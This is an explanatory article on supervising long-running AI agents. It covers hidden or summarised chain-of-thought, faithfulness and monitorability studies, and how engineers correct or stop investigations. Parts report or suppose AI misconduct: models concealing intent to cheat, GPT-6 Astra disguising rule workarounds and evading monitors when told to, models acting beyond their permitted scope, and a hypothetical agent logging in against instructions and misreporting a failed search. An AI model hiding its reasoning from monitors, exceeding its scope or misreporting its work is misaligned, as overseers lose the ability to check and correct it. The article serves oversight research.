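In their own experiments, Salle and colleagues had agents reproduce papers, rebuild programs and train small models, saving their progress in files. They varied when the agents' context was compacted, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. This made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, even though the OpenAI models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest setting. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 on reproducing papers when it compacted at 260,000 tokens or later, but only 0.38 at 160,000. Each score comes from at most six runs, so the experiments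 could easily have missed small differences. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether an agent still knows its limits.

Saving the old context to a file does not solve the problem by itself. Salle and colleagues had the harness write the full history to disk before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. None of the models did clearly better, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent that has forgotten a limit may have no reason to look it up.

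Once the agent has confirmed that the suspicious commands run every fifteen minutes, the harness can delete the 2,880 log entries, because the agent can retrieve them again. The limit on logging in, the error from the failed search and the doubt about the 3 a.m. login take up only a few lines, so the harness can keep them word for word outside the summary, in a record like Slack's Journal.

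## How much of the model's reasoning a person can see

An agent may express doubt about a 3 a.m. login only in its reasoning, which the engineer supervising it may not be able to read. Depending on the provider and settings, the engineer may get the full chain of thought, a summary of it, an encrypted block or nothing.

Suppose the agent finds the login at step 40, reasons about it and moves on to another server. The table shows what the engineer might find in the record of that step.

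| Level of access | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Full chain of thought | "Probably maintenance, but I haven't checked the schedule. The search for logins also returned an error, so I should run it again." |
| Reasoning summary | "Considering whether the login was maintenance." |
| Encrypted block | A long string of unreadable characters |
| Nothing | Only the next query |

The engineer would learn from the full text that nobody has checked the explanation and that the search failed. This summary includes the explanation but omits both of those facts. The harness sends the encrypted block back with the next call, and the provider decrypts it so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

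### What each provider returns

| Provider | Default | With a different setting | Full text available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 5 and later | Empty text and an encrypted copy of the reasoning | Summary, or progress updates only (beta) | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | Summary and an encrypted copy | Empty text | No |
| OpenAI | No readable reasoning | Summary, on models that support it | No |
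| Google | No summary, only an encrypted signature | Summary | No |
| DeepSeek | Full text in a separate field | – | Yes |
| Xiaomi | Full text in a separate field | – | Yes |

These defaults apply to the interfaces through which a harness calls the model. A company that buys a finished agent sees only what the agent's maker passes on, which may be less.

Anthropic also omits the text by default on Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. A developer who moves an agent from Opus 4.6 to a Claude 5 model without changing the setting will lose the summaries, and may not notice because the thinking blocks still arrive. Omitting the text lets the answer start sooner but does not reduce its cost. Some blocks stay encrypted for safety reasons even when the developer asks for summaries. Several recent Claude models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

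Some Claude models also write progress updates, short notes on what the agent has just found and what it will do next. In Anthropic's example, an agent has confirmed why a login test fails and is about to edit the file responsible. The model writes these notes for the person watching, so they may leave out doubts that appeared in its reasoning. Anthropic warns that the models write fewer updates at higher effort and in long chains of tool calls, which is when a supervisor is most likely to need them.

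OpenAI returns a summary of the model's reasoning only if the developer asks for one, and for its latest models the developer's organisation may first have to verify its identity. Even a requested summary may be blank. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which tested OpenAI models on human rights cases, reports that the summaries were often empty, so it assessed only the final answers. Hidden reasoning also limits research on agents, and it is why Xia and colleagues left closed models out of their study of search failures.

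Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a record that lists thought summaries, function calls and outputs in order, so a reader can match each summary to the action that followed. A summary may be missing if the request was simple or the model's thought was an image.

DeepSeek and Xiaomi publish the trained parameters of their models, so others can run them on their own machines and save everything the models write. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* explains that the company's own service also returns the chain of thought alongside the answer.

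### What a summary leaves out

A separate model writes the summaries of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says they preserve the key ideas, but the summarising model has to select those ideas. In an investigation, half a sentence about a schedule that hasn't been checked can matter more than a page of correct reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary and that some summaries were incomplete, including one that covered only how to format the answer.

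The final answer is an even smaller part of what the model writes. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) found that OpenAI's reasoning models often used more than ten times as many tokens for hidden reasoning as for the answer, and customers pay for both.

### What happens to the reasoning during a run

The model can often use reasoning that a person cannot read. How long the model keeps this reasoning depends on where each turn ends. A turn is everything the agent does between one message from a person and the next, so 200 steps without an interruption are a single turn.

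Within a turn, the model generally keeps its reasoning from one tool call to the next, provided the harness returns it or the provider stores it. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written for o3 and o4-mini, keeping the reasoning improved SWE-bench results by about 3%. Xiaomi's service rejects a request if the harness leaves out reasoning that accompanied a tool call, according to the company's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products*.

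On older Claude models, and by default on OpenAI models released before GPT-5.6, the model no longer receives its reasoning from earlier turns once a person sends a new message. If the engineer interrupts such an agent at step 41 to ask about another server, the agent still has the queries and results but loses the thought that it should repeat the failed search. An interruption meant to improve the investigation could therefore make the agent forget a step it had planned.

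The table shows what happens on newer models.

| Event | Claude | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| A person sends a new message | The model keeps its earlier reasoning | GPT-5.6 models keep it by default |
| The harness switches to another model | Depends on the pair: Fable 5.1 can read Opus 5.5's reasoning, but not the reverse | The new model can use it only if it is in the same family and at least as capable |
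| The harness rewrites an earlier tool result | On the newest models, the request may fail | From GPT-6.2, OpenAI removes the reasoning that follows the change |

If the agent made a tool call, DeepSeek requires the harness to return the reasoning in all later turns. Otherwise, DeepSeek ignores the old reasoning. Google can manage the reasoning history on its own servers, but a harness that keeps its own history has to return every thought block unchanged. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* says that Gemini 3 models check for missing signatures more strictly than earlier Gemini models.

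These rules can interfere with attempts to save money. A company might use an expensive model to plan an investigation and a cheaper one to finish it, but switching to a less capable OpenAI model removes the earlier reasoning. Removing it could help if the reasoning was wrong, since models tend to repeat mistakes in their context, but it could also delete the only mention of the failed search.

Clearing old tool results can have the same effect. On GPT-6.2 and later, replacing them with placeholders counts as rewriting the history, so the model loses its later reasoning as well as the results. Deleting whole items without editing the rest does not by itself cause this loss. OpenAI reports each removal and the reason for it in the response, and a harness can save those reports. Anthropic returns no error when it drops reasoning that a new model can't read.

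With the default settings on Claude 5 models, the record contains the queries, results and answers, but the agent's reasoning is encrypted. An engineer who reads the record later therefore has less to work with than the model had. The display setting controls what each response contains when it arrives, so turning on summaries later doesn't add them to earlier responses. The engineer also can't write a correction in the empty reasoning field, because Anthropic ignores any text placed there and restores the original reasoning from the encrypted copy.

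OpenAI and Google report how many tokens the model used for reasoning. In OpenAI's example, a request for a joke produced 148 tokens, of which 128 were hidden reasoning. A sudden rise in that number might suggest that the agent found a step difficult, but the engineer can't tell why from the number.

### Why providers hide the reasoning

Providers hide reasoning partly because a rival can use it to train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a stronger one, a method called distillation. OpenAI says it removes reasoning when a conversation moves to another organisation or model family as a safeguard against this. The concern is reasonable, but hiding the text protects the provider without helping the customer check the agent's work.

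Anthropic also says that showing summaries instead of the full text prevents misuse, though it doesn't specify what kind. OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in 2024 when it released o1, its first reasoning model, saying it did not want to show users a chain of thought that it had not trained to follow its policies. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, takes this to mean that a model may need to write down forbidden information while working out whether it can answer. For example, a model might describe how a piece of malware works before deciding to leave those details out. Willison was unhappy with OpenAI's decision to hide the chain of thought.

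OpenAI's third reason is that it wants to monitor the reasoning. In its work on chain of thought monitoring, OpenAI found that models often state that they intend to cheat on a task, and that another model can detect this. But if training penalises such thoughts, models can learn to hide their intentions and cheat anyway. A company that shows users the raw reasoning has a reason to train the model to make it presentable, which could make it less useful for monitoring.

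This is a good argument against training models to have presentable thoughts, but a weaker one for hiding the text, because users can read a chain of thought without the provider training on their reactions. The provider's monitoring also can't replace the engineer's, because it looks for misconduct. An agent that guesses a login was maintenance isn't cheating, so the provider's monitor probably wouldn't flag the guess.

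### The dispute over Gemini

In May 2025, Google replaced the full reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries in AI Studio, its website for developers. Google had removed the full text from its programming interface months earlier, but developers could still read it in AI Studio and used it to find mistakes.

Many users objected to the summaries in a thread on Google's developer forum called *Massive Regression*. One had relied on the full reasoning to see where the model misunderstood a request and correct it, but with summaries had to guess whether the model had understood. This user also found the reasoning more candid than the answers, because it included criticism of the user's work that the answers left out.

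VentureBeat reported similar complaints. One developer could no longer diagnose faults accurately, another got stuck in repeated attempts to fix them, and a third had used the full reasoning to tune agents that carry out a series of tasks. These are individual accounts, and nobody measured how much longer it took to find a fault. The problem is plausible, though, because two different misunderstandings can lead to the same wrong answer but need different corrections.

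Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied in *Massive Regression* that the summaries were "purely cosmetic", meaning that the model still reasoned in full. His reply addressed a complaint about the quality of Gemini's output, but not the complaint that developers could no longer see its mistakes. Kilpatrick argued that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app, where he considered summaries an improvement. He accepted that developers had good uses for the full text and said Google could explore bringing it back to AI Studio.

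Other Google staff conceded in *Massive Regression* that the summaries lacked the detail developers needed to debug prompts and check the model's assumptions. A product manager promised earlier notice of such changes. Kilpatrick also thought access to the full reasoning might become essential as models did more of their work in the reasoning steps. More than a year later, Google still gives developers only summaries of Gemini 3's reasoning, according to its documentation.

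Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, was less convinced that developers had lost something valuable. He told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of the raw text, and that DeepSeek R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. He thought summaries would probably be easier to understand, but questioned whether they reflect how the model reached its answer, a doubt that also applies to the raw text.

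People can't read everything an agent writes in a long run. If an agent writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning at each of 200 steps, the total is roughly 150,000 words, or about ten hours of reading. Summaries a fifth as long would still take two hours. An engineer with the full text can instead search it, for example for every mention of a backup server, or have another model look for explanations the agent never checked. If the engineer has only a summary, neither method will find a doubt that the summary left out.

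### What stays visible

No matter what the provider hides, a harness that runs the agent's tools can save every tool call and result, the files the agent creates, and any plan it writes outside its reasoning. This record is less complete if the provider runs the tools or coordinates several agents itself. According to *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, services that do this have more hidden operations than an ordinary reasoning model.

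The engineer can see from the saved record that the search for logins failed, that the agent never repeated it, and that the final report still says nobody used the password. The engineer can also see that the agent logged in to the backup server against instructions, but can't tell why.

Messages that the agent writes during the run may help a person follow its reasoning. OpenAI lets a harness label these messages as commentary to distinguish them from the final answer, and warns that if the harness loses the labels, an early remark, such as a plan to inspect the logs, can be mistaken for the final answer.

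A company can also require the agent to keep a written record, like Slack's Journal, of its hypotheses, failed queries and unchecked explanations. The engineer can read this record while the agent is still working, and the model doesn't have to reveal its internal reasoning. The agent may leave things out, but an engineer who read an entry such as "3 a.m. login, probably maintenance, not checked" would know which query to ask for next.

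## How far the visible reasoning can be relied on

An engineer who can read an agent's full chain of thought still has to decide how much of it to believe. The text may leave out what led the agent to a conclusion, or give a reason that had little influence on that conclusion.

Suppose the ticket for the security alert includes a colleague's remark that the 3 a.m. login was probably maintenance. The remark leads the agent to the same conclusion, but the agent writes: "The address looks like one the operations team uses, so this is maintenance. I'll skip the other servers and write the report." This explanation is misleading because it leaves out the remark. The engineer can still see from it that the agent is about to stop investigating, and can intervene before it does.

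Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what produced the model's output. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour from its chain of thought and actions. The agent's explanation has low faithfulness but good monitorability. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that reasoning can be useful evidence for a monitor without being a faithful explanation.

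### Tests with planted hints

Researchers can't directly observe a model's true reasons, so they test its chain of thought by introducing a reason themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they assume the hint caused the switch and check whether the chain of thought cites the hint.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge hints that influence them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

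Young repeated the test on 12 open models, with more explicit hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs. Young then measured disclosure in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. In the other, software searched for telltale phrases, such as mentions of what a professor believes, and a panel of three models judged the responses that contained no such phrases.

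| What the hint said | Disclosed, according to Claude | Disclosed, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

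The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that only about half of the responses relied on the professor's opinion. A disclosure rate therefore means little without the rule for counting disclosures. By Claude's count, the average disclosure rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure Young gives from Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

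Some of the switches may also have happened by chance. In a sixth test, Young added no text and only moved the target answer to first place, and the models switched to it 186 times. If a similar number of the switches in the first row were accidental, the models would have had no influence to disclose in more than a quarter of those 650 cases.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that a model can leave out a hint without being unfaithful. The model's internal computation may not translate neatly into steps, so any readable account has to omit something. This is a fair criticism of using disclosure rates to measure honesty. It changes little for an engineer, who still needs to know that a remark in the ticket was decisive, no matter why the visible reasoning left it out.

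Young's results also show how much information an engineer loses when a provider hides the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and 0% of its final answers.

### How to score a monitor

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) directly measures monitorability with three types of test. In each, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did.

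| Type of test | What the monitor has to work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a planted change influenced the answer | Did a hint change the model's choice? |
| Process | Which steps the model took | Which theorem did it use to solve the problem? |
| Outcome-property | Whether the result has a certain property | Did the model cheat on a programming task? |

A useful monitor has to catch the cases that matter without flagging everything else. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases it correctly clears. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes the measure for outcome tests, the g-mean, as the geometric mean of the two. OpenAI now reports its square:

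g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero.

Intervention tests need an extra calculation, because the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, set it out as follows. If p₀ is the chance of the answer without the hint and p₁ the chance with it, then the share of those answers that the hint must have influenced is at least

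R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose the agent blames maintenance in 20 of 100 runs without the colleague's remark and in 50 of 100 runs with it. The remark influenced at least 30 of those 50 conclusions, so R is 0.6. If the agent cites the remark in 12 of the 50, the disclosure rate is 0.24 and the score is 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.4. The calculation doesn't show which runs the remark influenced, so a low score is a warning about the agent's explanations in general, not evidence that a particular one is false.

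OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the tests to newer models and reports the same two patterns as Guan and colleagues. Monitorability generally rises as models reason longer, and monitors that can read the reasoning do substantially better than monitors that see only actions and final outputs. A company that lowers an agent's effort setting to save tokens may therefore also make the agent harder to check.

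### When a model has to reason in text

Longer reasoning may be more informative because hard problems force a model to use the text as working memory. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases this argument on the design of the transformer, which underlies nearly all leading language models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, in one direction only. A result from the last layer can return to the first only if the model writes it as a token and then reads it. A calculation with more dependent steps than the layers can handle therefore has to pass through the text. People can usually follow that text because the model learnt to write from human language.

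The argument doesn't cover every step of a difficult task. A model may write out easy steps from habit, but it doesn't need to. Even at step 150 of a hard investigation, it may decide that a login was maintenance without writing any reasoning. The whole investigation is too long for one pass through the model's layers, but the agent can keep track of it through its queries, their results and its notes without ever explaining why it judged the login to be maintenance.

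An experiment in METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* supports the argument for cases where a model must reason to use the hidden influence. METR found that the three kinds of Anthropic hint it replicated were simple enough for models to use without reasoning, so it wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty to maths problems that the models could not solve. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

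In 21,272 runs where the clue was too complex to use without a chain of thought, METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown its working nor mentioned the clue. METR used a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which doing either was enough, even if the model lied about its source. For example, given the clue "7 + 8 * 2", a model could write that it had dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7. This would count as faithful because a reader can see how the model got the answer, even though it made up the dream.

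METR also had OpenAI's o3 judge whether the model had used a clue, without showing o3 the clue. It caught 99.3% of the cases and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs without a clue. It did almost as well on clues that the models could use without reasoning. However, METR had to prompt the models in an unusual way to make them use the clues, and each task was a single maths problem. A sudden correct answer to a problem the model can't solve is also easier to notice than a slight bias in an investigation.

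Bürger and colleagues looked for such biases. They gave models medical cases that they could rarely diagnose correctly without reasoning, then removed one detail at a time to see how the answers changed. For Qwen3-8B on thyroid disease, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason.

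These diagnoses needed written reasoning, so the model can't have settled on them first and justified them afterwards. But the detail might still have tipped the answer once the reasoning was complete. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning written without the detail and added the detail at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the usual effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the reasoning, which the detail changed without being cited as a reason.

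The two studies' results are consistent. METR's models had to work through the clue, so that work appeared in their visible reasoning, while the detail in the medical cases only had to influence reasoning the model was already doing. Bürger and colleagues suggest that an influence becomes visible when a model has to spend many consecutive tokens on it, but they have not tested this, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters. In an investigation, a server's name or an alert's severity label could have the same kind of effect as the patient's sex. The agent's argument for maintenance would look sound at every step, and the engineer would have no sign that a different label would have led to a different argument.

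### Useful but fragile

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, argue that developers should try to preserve readable reasoning even though it is incomplete. Besides plans to cheat, it can reveal that a model is following malicious instructions, for example when the model writes that a website told it to transfer money. Reading the reasoning has also revealed faults in tests, such as broken tools that made a model look less capable than it was.

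"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" calls the visibility of a model's reasoning fragile because it depends on how companies currently train and build models. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the right answer gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning readable, and with enough of this training the text could drift away from ordinary English. Training the reasoning to look good could make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Even training only the final answers to look good could affect the reasoning, because the same model writes both. New designs may also let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

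*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as another cause of reduced monitorability. Showing users the full reasoning text would let them report problems but add to the pressure to make it presentable, and Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to show it. They ask developers to measure monitorability and publish the results.

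### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published such results with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and they were worse than its previous model's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The system card compares the two models under normal conditions, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor.

| What the monitor reads | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
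|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Less monitorable at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and outputs only | More monitorable |
| Everything | Less monitorable at most lengths |

Most of the decline comes from Astra writing shorter reasoning, or sometimes none. At medium effort, Astra wrote much less than GPT-5.6 Sol and scored lower on almost every test. In two tests, the gap remained even when the reasoning was equally long. In one of them, a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers to health questions, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason. Bürger and colleagues found the same kind of failure in much smaller models.

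Astra's wording could also mislead a reader. In a programming test, it often described a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment.

Astra's better result for actions is only partly encouraging. On some questions, its final answers cited the planted influence more often, but in a test where both models leaked confidential figures, it scored better because it hid them less skilfully.

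Astra can also do far more than earlier models without written reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may be about ten times as long. If so, Astra can now take more of the steps in an investigation without writing out its reasoning.

OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still correctly identified an official from his nickname, which required only recall. On a physics problem, Astra alternated capital and small letters as instructed, but it still wrote out the calculation in readable form.

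These examples fit the view that a model can hide reasoning it doesn't need more easily than reasoning it needs. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. Astra sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI instructed it to, but those tests don't measure how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI also found that Astra respects security restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. That doesn't help an engineer looking for an honest mistake, because a well-behaved agent can still leave out its reasons.

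OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra has more control over its reasoning. It is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalise the reasoning text directly, and quite confident that changes to the model's design aren't responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers more than once. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further. More passes through the layers would weaken the argument that long calculations have to appear in the text.

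### Reasoning over hundreds of steps

None of these experiments shows whether an agent's reasoning becomes more or less informative over a run. Korbak and colleagues note that faithfulness tests mostly use simple questions and answers. OpenAI included agents that use tools in its tests, but it reports results by the amount of reasoning, not by when in the run the agent wrote it.

The benefit of longer reasoning may not carry over to longer runs. An agent that writes 100 tokens at each of 200 steps produces 20,000 tokens, but the engineer has only about 100 to read for any one decision. Late in a run, the agent may also have less to explain because its earlier conclusions are already in the context. At step 150, for example, it can write "as this was maintenance" without repeating why.

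On the other hand, a long run gives the reader more chances to notice an influence. If an agent had a 20% chance of mentioning the colleague's remark at each of ten independent steps, it would mention it at least once in 89% of runs. But the steps are unlikely to be independent, and extra steps would hardly help reveal an influence that models almost never mention.

More text also means more false alarms. If METR's detector wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless steps, as it did with harmless maths solutions, an engineer would get about eight false alarms in a clean run of 200 steps. Monitors can also lose track of the order of events. In one of OpenAI's tests, the monitor missed two violations partly because it couldn't tell from the long reasoning whether the user had given approval before or after the agent ran the code. Two cases are too few to give a rate, but the order of events matters in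 most investigations.

Researchers could test how run length affects the visible reasoning by planting the same remark in many runs and having the agent make the same decision at step 5, 50 or 200. If the remark changed the decision equally often at each step but the agent cited it less often in its reasoning at step 200, the reasoning would have become less informative.

### When the reasoning is faithful but wrong

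A chain of thought can also accurately reflect what led to a decision and still be wrong. Suppose the agent misreads the failed search and concludes that nobody used the exposed password. At step 60, it writes that the backup server is safe because there were no logins with the password. That is its actual reason, so the text is faithful, and a monitor could use it to predict that the agent will not check the server.

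Other measures would miss the problem too. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores reasoning for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer. The agent's argument could get the top score on both. Search agents often admit doubt when they give wrong answers, but this agent states the premise as a fact, so the engineer would not see that sign either.

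A reader needs evidence from outside the reasoning to notice the error. In OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute describes earlier security incidents in which models wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then acted outside their permitted scope. Someone who knew the systems were real could have recognised the false premise as soon as it appeared in the text, but a monitor that read only the chain of thought could not have checked it.

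In the password case, the evidence is the error message from the failed search. A monitor with the whole record could find it, but might not connect it to a claim made dozens of steps later. The closest measurement of this is AgentHallu. Even the best model there usually failed to find the step that went wrong, although the runs were short and the models knew they were looking for a hallucination.

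The studies of faithfulness and monitorability do not measure how often people notice a false premise that an agent mistakenly repeats. An experiment could plant a failed search early in a long run, keep the runs in which the agent misreads it, and count how many reviewers trace the final conclusion back to the error. Giving some reviewers only the chain of thought and others the tool results as well would show how much the reasoning helps.

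## How people intervene in a running investigation

An engineer who spots a false premise while the agent is working can correct it before it shapes the rest of the investigation. The engineer can change the plan, stop the run, send a message, edit the agent's notes, return the run to an earlier state, or start again with a new brief. The best choice depends largely on what each option leaves in the agent's context.

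| Means of steering | What enters the context | What error can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | The plan and the person's approval | A wrong assumption in the plan, which now looks confirmed |
| Stopping the run | A note about the interruption and any partial output | Everything the agent had wrong before it stopped |
| Adding a message | The correction, after everything else | The false statement and the decisions based on it |
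| Editing the plan or notes | The new wording in place of the old | Copies of the old wording elsewhere in the record |
| Returning to an earlier state | Nothing, unless the person adds a message | Errors from before that point, and changes outside the context |
| Restarting with a clean brief | Only what the person writes | Errors that the person copies into the brief |

Approving a plan can catch a misunderstood task, but the agent has little evidence at that point, so there are few findings to correct. Some systems involve the person more closely. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) notes that Magentic-UI lets a person and an agent draft the plan together. But in the password case, an engineer would approve a plan to search for logins with the exposed password, and the problem would arise only later, when the search fails and the agent treats that item as done.

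Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that programming agents should instead show people the points at which a run could go different ways, which they call control points. They complain that users can often accept or reject the work only after the agent has carried out its whole plan. In the password case, the decision not to check the other servers would be a control point. If the agent had consulted the engineer then, the engineer could have asked what the decision was based on.

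Editing the agent's notes works best when they are the main thing the model receives. In Slack's system, every agent reads the Journal but not the message history, so a corrected entry would reach all of them. In a harness that resends the full history, the old claim would still be in the agent's earlier messages.

Restarting removes the most text, and the new brief then determines what the agent knows. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes a programming assistant that restarts itself from a summary when a session runs out of context or steps. Sen found that just asking for a summary gave poor results and that a chronological account with reasons and code snippets worked better, though this finding comes from practical experience, not a controlled test.

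The new session's instructions tell the agent not to redo completed work. This saves effort but could also leave a false finding uncorrected. If the summary in the password case lists the login search as completed, the instructions rule out repeating the one query that would expose the mistake. An engineer who writes the brief by hand should therefore separate the log evidence from the previous agent's conclusions.

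### What happens when a person presses stop

AgentScope, an open-source toolkit from Alibaba for building agents, lets users interrupt a running agent. *AgentScope 1.0* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the harness first cancels the agent's loop. If the model was writing, the harness can save the unfinished text with a note that the user interrupted it. If a tool was returning results bit by bit, the harness keeps what has arrived and adds a message such as "tool execution was interrupted". It then calls a function named handle_interrupt, which developers can have send a fixed reply or ask the model to respond to the interruption.

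Without that message, an agent stopped after searching four of thirty days of logins might later mistake the partial result for one covering the whole month.

AgentScope can also pass information to an agent without asking for a reply, delete individual messages from its memory, and save and restore its state. A developer could use saved states to let people return a run to an earlier step.

None of this undoes what the agent has already done elsewhere. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and pointed out that designers have to decide whether an interrupted agent should stop at once, finish its current step or reverse recent actions. The right choice depends on the action. An agent reading logs can stop anywhere, but one replacing the exposed password on ten servers could leave half of them unable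 to connect to the rest if it stopped partway. Some systems also let the person take over, for example by operating the browser directly. The agent then needs to find out what the person changed.

A message may also arrive too late. In the first version of PagerDuty's agent, engineers could not add anything during a run. If they knew that someone had updated a service ten minutes before the alert, they had to wait for the agent to finish and then restart it with that fact. The orchestration software PagerDuty tried next accepted no outside input until every parallel sub-agent had finished.

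PagerDuty then built a prototype that put the engineer's messages and the sub-agents' results in one queue. In a simple queue, a request to check the deployment logs could wait behind three results, and the investigation might end before the agent read it. PagerDuty solved this by moving messages from people to the front. It also gave each sub-agent an identifier linking it to the agent that started it, so that an order to stop would reach the right sub-agents. All this made the system more complex and costly to build.

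An engineer who sends a correction can't assume the model has received it. The harness can help by showing which step first included the message.

### A false assumption at step 40

Suppose the login search in the password case failed at step 25, but the agent wrote that nobody had used the password in thirty days. At step 39, it retrieves a log with the 3 a.m. login to the backup server. At step 40, it writes, "Nobody has used the password, so this is maintenance." The engineer sees this and remembers that the search returned an error.

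The engineer could add a message after step 40 saying that the search failed and that the agent should run it again. The agent keeps all its evidence and learns why its conclusion was unsafe. But the context still contains the false claim from step 25, the conclusion from step 40 and the decision not to check the other servers. Because the correction mentions only the search, the agent could rerun the search, find a suspicious login and still not reconsider checking the other servers.

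The engineer could instead return the run to the end of step 39. This deletes the sentence about maintenance, but not the claim it was based on. If the engineer adds nothing, the model receives the same text as before and will probably reach the same conclusion. Returning to step 39 would be enough only if the error had first appeared at step 40, for example if the agent had guessed that the login was maintenance. Even then, the engineer should say what the agent has to check.

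To remove the original claim, the engineer has to go back to the end of step 24.

| | Message after step 40 | Return to step 39 | Return to step 24, with a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody has used the password" | Remains | Remains | Gone |
| "This is maintenance" | Remains | Gone | Gone |
| Decision not to check other servers | Remains | Remains | Gone |
| Evidence from steps 25 to 39 | Kept | Kept | Lost, unless the message includes it |
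| Explanation of the mistake | In the message | None | In the message |

The third option discards up to sixteen steps of work, though the engineer can save some of it by mentioning the 3 a.m. login in the message. It is worthwhile if much of that work relied on the false claim. If the agent spent those steps gathering logs that would have been useful anyway, a message that lists every affected decision is probably better. It also avoids the risk that the agent never finds the 3 a.m. login again.

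Editing the claim at step 25 while leaving the later steps in place makes the record contradict itself. The agent would see that the search had failed and then, a few steps later, read its own decisions that assume it had succeeded. On the newest OpenAI models, changing an earlier tool result also removes the hidden reasoning that follows it.

Returning an agent to an earlier step changes its context but doesn't undo its actions. If the agent closed the alert at step 38 and is returned to step 24, the alert stays closed and the agent doesn't know that. In software projects, each run can be given its own copy of the code to protect the original. Sen's assistant does this by putting each task on a separate branch, which a person can review or discard. An email or a login can't be discarded this way, so the message that accompanies the return should list any such actions.

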